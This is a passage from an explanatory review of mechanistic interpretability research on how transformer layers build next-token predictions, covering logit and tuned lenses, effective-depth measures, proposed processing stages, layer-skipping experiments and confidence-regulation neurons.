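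This would also explain the same paper's puzzling results for an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The places still tended to settle in order, with an average τ of 0.082, and the classifier reached 86%, against a chance level of 33%. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order comes from the architecture. If so, the order isn't good evidence that training taught the model to decide on one token at a time.

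However, runners-up that settle earlier are more often correct. When GPT-2's top guess was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. The extra layers may have made the early runners-up more accurate, or those runners-up may have come from more predictable text.

### Early guesses and how many survive

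Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find out which tokens rank first before a prediction settles in four models: the 48-layer GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia articles off at random points, had each model predict the next token, and sorted the top guess at every layer by how frequent the token is in Wikipedia.

The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B they accounted for more than 75% of top guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent made up about 10% of early guesses, and their share roughly quadrupled by the last layer.

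Gupta and colleagues then measured the flip rate, the share of a layer's top guesses that differ from the model's final prediction. Across the models, about 60 to 80% of early guesses changed by the final layer. In Pythia 6.9B, almost 80% of the first layer's guesses changed when the guessed token was very frequent, and nearly all changed when it was rare.

The 20 to 40% of early guesses that match the final prediction had not necessarily settled. A lens that always output "the" would be right whenever the model's final prediction was "the", without using any information from the vector. The flip rate also compares each layer only with the final one, so a guess that changes and later changes back still counts as a match. Fewer early guesses would count as settled by the stricter standard of prediction depth.

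The frequent words in early layers are unlikely to result from how the tuned lens was trained, even though common tokens influence that training most. In the retraining test described earlier, Gupta and colleagues reduced the influence of "the" to that of a word ranked somewhere between 101st and 1,000th. "The" was still the top prediction in early layers much more often than words that actually have those ranks. The earlier doubt about the lens's fixed offset remains.

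The logit lens gives very different results for the same layers. Frequent words were a minority of its early guesses, and most guesses came from outside the top thousand. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early layers, since most of the vocabulary lies outside the top thousand and a more or less random guess will usually land there. Which tokens appear as early guesses therefore depends heavily on the lens, but few of them survive with either one.

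*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports a similar survival rate in newer and larger models. It uses lenses of the tuned-lens type, trained for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32B models, the lens ranked the final token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. Across the models, the share rose from 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers. The logit lens recovered almost none of the final tokens in the two 32B models until the late layers.

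### Three measures of effective depth

Saturation events and flip rates describe the top guess. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied a broader change, the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining what it already has. They call this layer the effective depth, a term from Csordás and colleagues, and use three numerical rules to locate it.

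#### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream it adds to is positive when the layer strengthens what is already there, negative when it erases some of it, and near zero when it writes something new. In the Qwen2.5 models, the values were negative in most of the first half of the network and turned positive past the middle. The effective depth is the layer where the values turn positive, after averaging over whole layers, attention outputs and MLP outputs.

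#### KL divergence

The second rule uses the logit lens to measure the KL divergence between each layer's distribution and the final output. It selects the layer where this divergence drops below half its maximum across layers.

#### Top-5 overlap

The third rule compares the logit lens's five most likely tokens at each layer with the five most likely in the final output. It returns the first layer where the average overlap exceeds 0.3, or more than 1.5 of the five tokens.

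Hu and colleagues applied these rules to models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the base models' results on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible ending for a short text. The paper numbers layers from 0, so layer 43 of 64 is the 44th, or 69% of the way up.

| Model | Number of layers | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-5 overlap above 0.3 |
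|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 20 (75%) | 23 (86%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 60 (95%) | 61 (97%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use about the same proportion of their depth as smaller ones. The cosine results, which stay between 58% and 69%, fit this well. If the proportion is constant, a deeper model has more layers after the transition. The 32B model has 20 such layers, compared with 11 in the 1.5B model.

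The lens results fit less well. The KL figure rises from 75% in the smallest model to 95% in the largest, which Hu and colleagues describe as a mild upward trend. The evidence on depth is also thin, because the four model sizes cover only three depths (the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers) and the models also differ in width.

Training a model to reason at length made almost no difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had further trained the same base models on long written solutions from its reasoning model R1. Hu and colleagues thought these models might do more computation in each pass through the layers. On HellaSwag and on problems from AIME 2024, a high school maths contest, none of the three measures moved by more than two layers in any of the four sizes. Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to longer written solutions, which give the model more passes through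 the same layers. An average over many tokens could still hide a few that settle later, a possibility discussed in a later section.

One result shows how easily the KL rule can fail. For the 1.5B reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it returned layer 1. The same rule gave layer 20 for that model on HellaSwag and layer 24 on AIME, and the other two rules gave 16 and 23 on GSM8K. This is probably because the rule sets its threshold at half the maximum divergence. Suppose the divergence is 20 bits at layer 0, about 9 bits from layer 1 to layer 21, and close to zero after that. The threshold is then 10 bits, so the rule returns layer 1, although the distribution there is still very far from the final one. If the divergence at layer 0 were 12 bits, the threshold would be 6 and the rule would return layer 22. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple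 and somewhat unstable, especially the two lens-based ones.

### Why the answers differ so much

In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine rule gives layer 43 and the lens rules give layers 60 and 61, a gap of more than a quarter of the network. In the 14B model, the gap between the cosine and overlap rules is 18 of 48 layers, or 38%.

Much of this gap arises because the cosine rule measures whether a layer's update points in the same direction as the stream, not whether the prediction changes. A layer can strengthen what is already in the stream and still change the top guess. Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds (3, 2.5), the scores for "the" and "Paris", and the next layer adds (0.5, 1.5). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.85, so by this measure the layer is refining. But the stream is now (3.5, 4), and "Paris" has overtaken "the". Layer 43 may well be where Qwen2.5-32B starts to reinforce its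 existing features, but its top token could still change after that.

The lens rules measure predictions, but neither tests whether a prediction has become final. An average overlap of 0.3 is low, and a layer could reach it without ranking the right token first. Half the maximum divergence can also be large, as the 10-bit example shows. Even so, Qwen2.5-32B meets these lenient conditions only in its last few layers.

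The logit lens probably causes part of this delay, because it can miss information that a middle layer holds in a different form. Lombardo and colleagues found that in two models, including Qwen2.5-32B, the logit lens detected almost nothing until late, while a trained lens ranked the model's final prediction first at a fifth of positions from the start. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found a similar shift in Gemma-2-2B. For geography questions, the lens score at layer 22 of 26 was 0.26 with the logit lens and 0.70 with the tuned lens.

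Even trained lenses give different prediction depths. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared several lenses on a model with 8 billion parameters. A lens trained to match the full output distribution showed predictions settling four to five layers earlier, on average, than lenses trained on only part of the distribution. The logit lens's prediction depth was within one layer of the full lens's in only 25% of cases, and the correlation between the two depths was 0.24. The choice of lens can therefore change which tokens appear to settle early, as well as the average depth.

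Some late settling remains even with a better lens. In the 12-layer model from *Darkness Visible*, the top guess after eight layers was right for 17% of tokens with the logit lens and 25% with the tuned lens. The model's final output was right for 39%, so by the tuned lens more than a third of its accuracy came from the last four layers.

The logit lens probably tends to put the settling point too late, while the tuned lens may put it too early because it can predict what later layers will compute. For most tokens, the prediction likely settles at a layer between the two estimates.

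### Questions about tables and other recent evidence

The overlap rule has since given similar results on a wider range of models. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 2,000 tasks that required answering a question about a table or checking a statement against one. Most models first exceeded an overlap of 0.3 between 75% and 90% of the way through their layers. The lowest figure was 67%, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the highest was 94%, for a larger Qwen3 model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

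Qwen2.5-7B passed the threshold at layer 25 of 28, and so did three models of the same depth with specialized training on tables. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the first, general stage of training largely fixes what each layer does. Hu and colleagues similarly found that further training left the effective depth of reasoning models almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also measured a KL-based depth for seven of the models. On tables, it was never more than two layers from the overlap depth, and in two models the overlap threshold came first. The two lens rules therefore tend to agree, and most of the disagreement in the Qwen2.5 results comes from the cosine rule. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, however, since both lens rules use the same logit-lens readings.

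Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six open models as they generated their own text. The models had 7 to 21 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. In most of them, the lens also showed tokens settling in late layers. Both this study and the one on tables used the logit lens, so their estimates of the settling point are probably somewhat later than a trained lens would give.

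## In what stages do the layers build a prediction?

The top guess usually settles late, so most layers must be doing something other than choosing the next token. The best-known account, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), proposes four stages: the model joins pieces of words into words, works out what they mean in context, turns the meaning into candidate next tokens, and then narrows the candidates down. There is good evidence that the first layer is special and that something changes near the middle of the stack. The number of stages is less certain, and other researchers count two or three.

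### Gradual refinement and specialized parts

Staged accounts try to combine two older views of how a transformer works. In one, the iterative inference hypothesis, every layer adjusts a single running prediction in a direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues found evidence for this in Pythia 6.9B, where they measured a weak but consistent alignment between the layers' updates and the gradient.

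According to the circuit hypothesis, particular parts of the model do particular jobs, and later parts build on the output of earlier ones. An induction circuit, for example, uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text has just reached "Harry" again. The first head has already marked the position of "Potter" as coming after "Harry". The second head uses that mark to find "Potter" and raise its score, so it has to be in a later layer than the first.

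Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers for tabular data, call the two hypotheses non-competing. A layer can indeed hold parts of several circuits and still make only a small improvement overall. But the hypotheses suggest different results when someone changes the order of the layers. If every layer added a fixed vector to the stream, order wouldn't matter, because

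h + F₁ + F₂ = h + F₂ + F₁

Swapping two layers does harm only to the extent that one depends on the other's output. Deleting a layer also disrupts any layers that depend on its output, and it removes the layer's own contribution.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, or swapped it with its neighbour, in four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. Without retraining the altered models, they ran them on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original top guesses, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours changed the output distribution less than deleting a layer did. Much of what a middle layer contributes therefore doesn't depend on the exact order of the layers.

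The 72 to 95% range evidently leaves out the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. The model then spread its probability thinly over a large part of the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust partly because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2 models also have fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less.

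A model that still works without any one middle layer may not work without several (see the later section on this). The deletions here, like the earlier ones in Pythia 6.9B, don't show where the prediction forms.

### Detokenization

Tokenizers often split words into pieces, and the first stage, called detokenization, joins the pieces back together. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" in a model whose tokenizer splits the word into "Libert" and "arian". The same process seems to join separate words that name one thing, such as "Beats Music".

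To join pieces, a model needs attention heads that copy information from nearby positions, so Lad and colleagues measured how much of each layer's attention went to the previous five tokens. The share was highest in early layers and fell with depth. In the first few layers, attention also added larger vectors to the residual stream than the MLPs did.

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which would explain why removing it is so harmful. This applies especially to Pythia, because attention and the MLP run in parallel in each of its layers. The first MLP therefore receives only the current token, and all later layers were trained to use its output.

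Tabular models provide some independent support. In four of the six that Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested, skipping an early layer did the most damage. The two exceptions, TabICL and LimiX-2M, both process the input substantially before the first layer tested. If early layers mainly convert raw input into a form that later layers can use, models that have already done this should need them less.

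### Feature engineering

In the second stage, a model computes properties of the text that might help predict this token or later ones. Lad and colleagues tested this with Word-in-Context, a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. The task is to determine whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "river bank" and "bank account". The researchers trained probes on each layer's vectors to do this task. In every model family they tried, accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then declined.

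The next token doesn't become readable at the same rate. Through most of the first half of the model, the logit lens's distributions remained very uncertain and far from the final output in KL divergence. Lad and colleagues conclude that these layers produce features but don't yet use them to make a concrete prediction. The logit lens probably exaggerates the delay, because the trained lenses of Lombardo and colleagues recovered some final predictions in the earliest layers.

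Other work also finds that meaning is most accessible in the middle layers. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarizes a study of five models by Emily Cheng and colleagues. The models' vectors have 4,096 coordinates but vary along only about ten dimensions, and the number of dimensions peaks in the middle layers. At the peak, probes recover grammar and meaning better and surface features of the text less well. The peak disappears when the input is random text.

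The unspoken intermediate steps that the J-lens detects, such as "spider" in the question about legs, also belong to this stage. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on that work, places them in a band of intermediate layers.

### Prediction ensembling

From about the halfway point, the logit lens's readings begin to approach the final output and the MLPs become more important. Lad and colleagues attribute the change largely to prediction neurons. Each neuron supplies one of the fixed vectors whose weighted sum is the MLP's output. If w is that output vector and a is its weight, the neuron's activation, then the neuron's direct effect on the token scores, setting normalization aside, is

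a × (W_U · w)

Most neurons affect token scores across the vocabulary without a clear pattern. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small group of related tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of such a group. Lad and colleagues used an automated procedure to count both kinds in each layer. Prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of its depth.

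"Ensembling" is the idea that many neurons raise the scores of the same tokens, so no single neuron is decisive. Suppose ten neurons in different layers each add 0.3 to the score of "Paris". Together they add 3, which multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. Deleting a layer that contains one of them leaves nine, which still multiply the odds by about 15, so "Paris" probably stays in first place. This would explain why the models tolerate the loss of a layer even at depths where the prediction is forming.

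Lad and colleagues examined the idea with words ending in "-ing". They selected the 36 neurons whose output vectors differ most in how strongly they affect the scores of "-ing" tokens and of other tokens. Some promote "-ing" and others suppress it. The researchers then used probes to test how well the neurons' activations predict an "-ing" token. Kowshik and Loftus describe the case study as evidence of an ensembling effect. It is fairly weak evidence, because a probe should normally do better with more neurons to read, whether or not the model combines their contributions in the same way. Switching off the neurons one by one, and then together, would be a more direct test.

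### Residual sharpening

In the last few layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons become more common, until suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons. The output distribution also becomes more certain. The vectors that the MLPs write grow towards the end in all 16 models that Lad and colleagues examined, which include GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Lad and colleagues infer that the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and make unlikely tokens less probable.

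Lowering every other token's score by 1 has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the top token's score by 1, so suppression can raise the top token's probability without changing the prediction.

To test the idea, Lad and colleagues ran some layers twice. Repeating layers 5 to 7, for example, gives the order 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8. In the main experiment, they repeated blocks of five layers. Repeating blocks from the second half of the stack lowered the entropy of the final distribution, which means the model became more certain than usual. Repeating layers at about 80 to 90% of the depth also improved some benchmark results, including those of Qwen models on HellaSwag.

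The result fits late sharpening, but it can't distinguish between the last two stages. Repeating a layer full of prediction neurons also makes the distribution more certain, because a layer that adds 1 to the leading token's score will add roughly another 1 when it runs again. The change in the neuron counts is stronger evidence for a separate fourth stage.

### Which layers refine and which specialize

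Another experiment by Lad and colleagues bears on the choice between iterative inference and circuits. They swapped neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and the largest GPT-2 and compared what each part wrote to the stream before and after the move. In the second stage, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it had displaced than to its own, so its position affected its output more than its weights did. This would be expected under iterative inference, where neighbouring layers do overlapping work and each carries out the step that comes next.

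Past the middle, the MLPs behaved much more like specialists. A relocated MLP still wrote roughly its normal output, which was nearly orthogonal to the usual output of the layer it displaced. Attention showed no pattern common to both models, since Pythia's late attention outputs became more sensitive to their position while GPT-2's became more redundant. Each hypothesis may therefore describe a different part of the stack, but two models are too few to tell how general this division is.

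### Where the account is weak

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in more than one stage. Their curves are also averages over many tokens. If every prediction formed in a single jump, but at a different layer for each token, the average divergence from the final output would still fall smoothly and look like gradual refinement. The wide spread of settling points in the previous section makes this plausible.

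The first version of the paper called the four stages universal, but *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, presents them as a hypothesis and renames the last one "residual calibration". The largest model in the study has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Csordás and colleagues dispute the evidence from attention. They point out that a falling share of attention on the previous five tokens may mean that later layers look further back or attend to a broader set of tokens, so it doesn't show that those layers gather less context. They also describe the decline of attention relative to the MLPs as slight and gradual.

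Attention sinks could also explain the drop in local attention. In many models, middle-layer heads put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink. Suppose the text has 100 tokens. A head that attends to all of them equally gives 5% of its attention to the last five. A head that puts 95% on the first token and divides the rest equally gives them only about 0.25%. Local attention would appear to fall twentyfold from the first head to the second, even though the first had no preference for nearby tokens. The measurement is therefore consistent with detokenization but only weak evidence for it.

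Experiments by Csordás and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, a model ten times larger, also support a boundary near the middle. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream holds fairly steady in the first half, drops sharply around the midpoint and rises again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, layers start to strengthen existing features instead of erasing them, skipping a layer largely stops affecting later tokens, and the logit lens's readings start to approach the final output. These results divide the stack into two main parts, one that builds features and a later one that refines the current prediction.

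### A three-stage alternative

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) divides the stack differently. In its Mix-Compress-Refine account, early layers spread information widely between positions, middle layers mostly stop doing so, and the last layers make selective, token-specific adjustments. The table shows roughly how the three divisions line up.

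| Part of the stack | Four stages | Mix-Compress-Refine | Llama 3.1 70B experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Detokenization | Mixing (0–20% of depth) | Building features |
| Up to the middle | Feature engineering | Compression (20–85%) | Building features |
| After the middle | Prediction ensembling | Compression (20–85%) | Refining the current prediction |
| Last layers | Residual sharpening | Refinement (85–100%) | Refining, with larger outputs |

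The boundaries in this account come from massive activations, which are enormous values in the vector at the first position, usually a beginning-of-text marker. In several models, this vector suddenly grows by a factor of 1,000 or more. Many heads then use the position as an attention sink. The position passes on almost nothing, so a head that attends to it writes very little and is effectively switched off.

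Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove that such a vector forces the representation to be "compressed" in a specific sense. Let M be the squared length of the first vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, with c = M/R. The share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction is then at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. If the first vector is 100 times as long as each of 100 others, M is 10,000 and R is 100 in the same units, so c is 100. Even with α at zero, at least 99% of the total lies along one direction.

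Removing what the first layer's MLP writes at the first position in Llama 3 8B eliminated the massive activation, the compression and the sinks. In some other models, the sinks persisted after the compression was gone.

Compression in this sense mostly describes one vector. It doesn't require the other positions to lose information, so it needn't conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that dimensionality peaks in the middle layers. The claim that the middle layers distil meaning depends more on separate evidence from probes. Probes trained on multiple-choice questions and classification tasks do best at 25 to 75% of the depth and get worse towards the end.

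In the larger models, the logit lens's accuracy on multiple-choice questions stays flat until 40 to 60% of the depth and then climbs, so the improvement starts well inside the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't count this as another phase because the massive activations don't change there. Lad and colleagues start their third stage at about this depth. Part of the disagreement over the number of stages therefore comes from what each paper measures.

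Lad and colleagues call early attention local, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call it diffuse. Both descriptions can be true, as the 100-token example shows. In the last layers, however, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find many heads that attend sharply to the previous or current token, mainly in models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order. GPT-2 doesn't use it, so late layers may use attention differently across models.

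Gupta and colleagues propose yet another division, Guess-then-Refine, based on the frequent words that their lens shows in early layers.

### Larger models and other designs

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested Mix-Compress-Refine on the widest range of model sizes, from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. But they tested the three largest models, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and GPT OSS 120B, on only one maths problem. All three showed the massive activations, sinks and compression. GPT OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP parameters in a layer. The experiment didn't count prediction or suppression neurons or delete layers, so it doesn't show whether the four stages hold in mixture-of-experts models.

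The design of the attention layers can make the pattern less clear. GPT OSS alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers limited to a nearby window. In its 20-billion-parameter version, the sinks appear and disappear from one layer to the next. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer, but suggests that gated attention, which lets a model filter information at every layer, may reduce or remove the need for a separate compression phase.

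*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) examines models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, each pass repeated a cycle of stages like an ordinary model's. Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, developed a cycle similar to Llama's even though it was trained with looping from the start. Its logit-lens accuracy dropped at the start of each pass after the first and then recovered, so the block's early layers were converting a nearly finished prediction back into a less readable form before refining it again.

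Two other looped models were less typical. Blayney and colleagues knew of no ordinary model with Huginn's pattern of attention, which they attribute to its repeated normalization of the residual stream. Parcae's stages matched those of an unlooped model with the same architecture, but differed from those of older language models. Stages therefore seem to develop readily in training, but their form depends on the architecture.

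Rezaei Balef and colleagues found stages in the tabular models similar to the four in language models, but spread differently over the layers. The ensembling stage was clear in only two of the six models. Swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models, and removing the last layer did less harm.

They also trained a small tabular model with a single layer that runs up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six separate layers, while a single layer that ran only once did clearly worse. At that scale, the model didn't need different weights for each stage. Of these studies, this experiment gives the most direct support for iterative inference. However, the repeated-layer and six-layer models both fell short of the best tabular systems, and predicting a column in a table may need less specialized knowledge than predicting the next word.

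## What do late layers do once the top guess is fixed?

Late layers mostly adjust probabilities. Under some conditions, such as a prompt full of wrong examples, they replace a good answer with a worse one.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues began their study of this model by measuring how much each layer adds to the residual stream. If a is what attention writes, m is what the MLP writes and h is the stream the layer receives, the layer's relative contribution is

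|a + m| / |h|

where the bars stand for a vector's length. A layer that adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 100 contributes 0.05. The drop in this ratio near the middle of the 80-layer model, mentioned earlier, is largest for attention. But length is a poor guide to importance. A short vector in a direction that the unembedding reads can change the prediction more than a long vector in a direction it ignores.

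The next experiment therefore tested what depends on each layer. The researchers ran a prompt through the model and recorded the stream. They then ran the same prompt without layer s, so that the next layer received exactly what layer s had received. For every layer l above s, they compared the outputs from the two runs:

change = |output of l − output of l without s| / |output of l|

A value of 0 means that layer l wrote the same vector whether or not an earlier layer was skipped. The measure uses the largest value over all positions and prompts, because some late layers might matter for only a few tokens. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little.

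They also measured the straight-line distance between the final probabilities with and without each layer. For example, if skipping a layer moves 0.25 of the probability from "Paris" to "Lyon", the distance is √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. By this measure, the late layers were about as important as the early ones.

A third experiment separated each layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones. The researchers chose a position in the text, skipped a layer at that position and all earlier positions, and measured the effect only on the positions that followed. Skipping a first-half layer substantially affected these later positions, because attention there reads from the altered vectors. Skipping a second-half layer had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

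Some decline towards the top is unavoidable, because a layer can influence later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none. But layer 45 has 35 layers above it that could use its output, so this limit can't explain a drop that begins near the middle.

The text also stayed the same in both runs. When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of its input, so a late layer that changes the choice can change all the text that follows. The experiment shows only that late layers pass little to future positions through the residual stream.

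### Independent, but not idle

An idle layer would leave the output unchanged when skipped. These late layers do change the output, but mostly through what they write themselves.

Suppose that "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 1 point after layer 60, and that three later layers add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, bringing the lead to 2.2. If the three layers work independently, skipping the first removes only its own 0.5. The lead falls to 1.7, and the odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" fall from about 9 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1. Suppose instead that the first layer detects that the next word should be a capital city, and the other two need this information to raise the score of "Paris". Skipping the first layer then removes all 1.2 points. The layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B behave more like the independent layers, and those in the first half more like the dependent ones.

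This independence may be partly due to the small size of the late contributions. Removing a vector 5% as long as the stream turns the stream by at most about 3 degrees, so the layers above still receive nearly the same input. The late layers could therefore be doing closely related work and still appear independent in this test.

The finding that late layers matter as much as early ones is based on only ten maths problems and, again, on the largest effect over all positions. One token on which the model was undecided would be enough to make a layer look important, so the result doesn't show that every late layer makes a large difference to a typical token.

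Csordás and colleagues found the same division in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, somewhat increased every layer's effect on future predictions in the 70B model, but the contrast between the halves remained. This contrast was weaker in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. In the 32B version, late layers contributed more than early ones, and the model seemed to start combining information across positions only around layer 40, but its late layers still had little effect on future predictions.

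Late layers may still compute information that could help predict later tokens. In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) took what Qwen3-4B had added to the stream between layers 13 and 26 and fed it back into layer 13. This lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25.6 to 24.0. Feeding back the whole vector from layer 26 helped less, and feeding back layer 13's own vector made almost no difference.

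They then built a version that passes such additions from one token to the early layers of the next, and trained a small network to choose which layers to connect. On a similar test, this reduced the same model's perplexity from 21.6 to 19.0. An ordinary transformer has no route from a late layer back to an earlier one, so late layers could compute something useful to future tokens even though those tokens make little use of them. However, the first test used layers from both sides of the model's middle, so it doesn't isolate the second half.

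### Why changing the probabilities is worthwhile

Training rewards better probabilities even when the top guess stays the same. The loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits. Take the earlier example in which the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.55 to 0.80, and treat all other tokens as a single outcome:

| What the text says next | Loss with "Paris" at 0.55 | Loss with "Paris" at 0.80 | Change |
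|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.86 | 0.32 | −0.54 |
| Anything else | 1.15 | 2.32 | +1.17 |

Both versions would have the same top-guess accuracy. But if "Paris" really is the next token 80% of the time, the average loss falls from 0.92 to 0.72 bits. This 0.20-bit drop equals the KL divergence between the two distributions in the first section. Compared with staying at 0.55, the extra confidence lowers the average loss only if "Paris" is right more than about 68% of the time.

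The order of the runners-up also matters. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80, but the text continues with "located". The loss is 5.6 bits if "located" has a probability of 0.02, but 3.3 bits if it has 0.10. A late layer could make that change by moving probability between the runners-up, leaving "Paris" at 0.80. This is one reason for late layers to keep reordering the runners-up, as the logit lens showed them doing in GPT-2.

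Csordás and colleagues find it surprising and apparently wasteful that a model uses half its layers to match the distribution this closely. Most practical uses depend on only a few top tokens. But the training loss depends on the probability assigned to whichever token comes next, so training encourages this use of the layers.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, traced some of these adjustments to particular neurons in the last layer. One kind, called entropy neurons, has long output vectors that barely change any token's score relative to the others. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so these neurons presumably do something useful enough to offset the penalty.

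Entropy neurons act through the final normalization. The residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the token scores that the unembedding produces. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, which makes the vector longer without adding to any token's score. Normalization then scales the whole vector down, including the part that does affect the scores, and this brings all the scores closer together.

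Suppose the readable part of the vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so normalization divides everything by twice as much. If the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, the scores become 2, 1 and 0. The top token's probability falls from 87% to 67%, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

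To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the loss changed, once with normalization working as usual and once with its scaling factor held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, only a small part of the effect remained when the scaling factor was held constant. The team found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA 2 7B.

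A second kind, token frequency neurons, changes the scores directly. These neurons move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text, which are a sensible default prediction when the model has little other information. One such neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This makes the model less confident because it is otherwise biased towards predicting common tokens more often than they occur.

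Reducing confidence can work as a hedge. One entropy neuron in the smallest GPT-2 slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. Its effect was especially strong on repeated text. Researchers repeated 100 tokens of text from web pages, which made the second copy easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more certain.

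The neuron appears to respond to the repetition-detecting attention heads in the middle of this 12-layer model. Disabling one of these heads by making it attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activation. A late adjustment can therefore depend heavily on earlier layers, even if late layers depend little on one another.

All these neurons are in the final layer, so they can't explain what the roughly 40 late layers of Llama 3.1 70B do. Late processing also doesn't always make a model more certain, because suppression neurons often make it less certain. The overall effect varies between models and tasks.

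*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) found that in language models trained further for reasoning, entropy stays high in readings from the middle layers and drops sharply in the final layers. By contrast, *RKSC* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was checking answers to difficult science questions, its entropy levelled off at around layer 19 of 28 and then changed by less than 0.04 nats (about 0.06 bits). A checking task may have only a few plausible outputs, which could explain the early plateau.

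*RKSC* concludes that the remaining layers don't affect the result of the check. Flat entropy alone can't establish this, because entropy is the same whether the model gives a 90% probability to "yes" or to "no".

### When late layers make the answer worse

Late layers sometimes overturn a top guess that was right. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) produced this effect in *Overthinking the Truth* by giving models misleading examples. In one toy task, the prompt labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model then had to label beet. The main experiments used 14 text-classification datasets and up to 40 examples per prompt, with each class always given the same wrong label.

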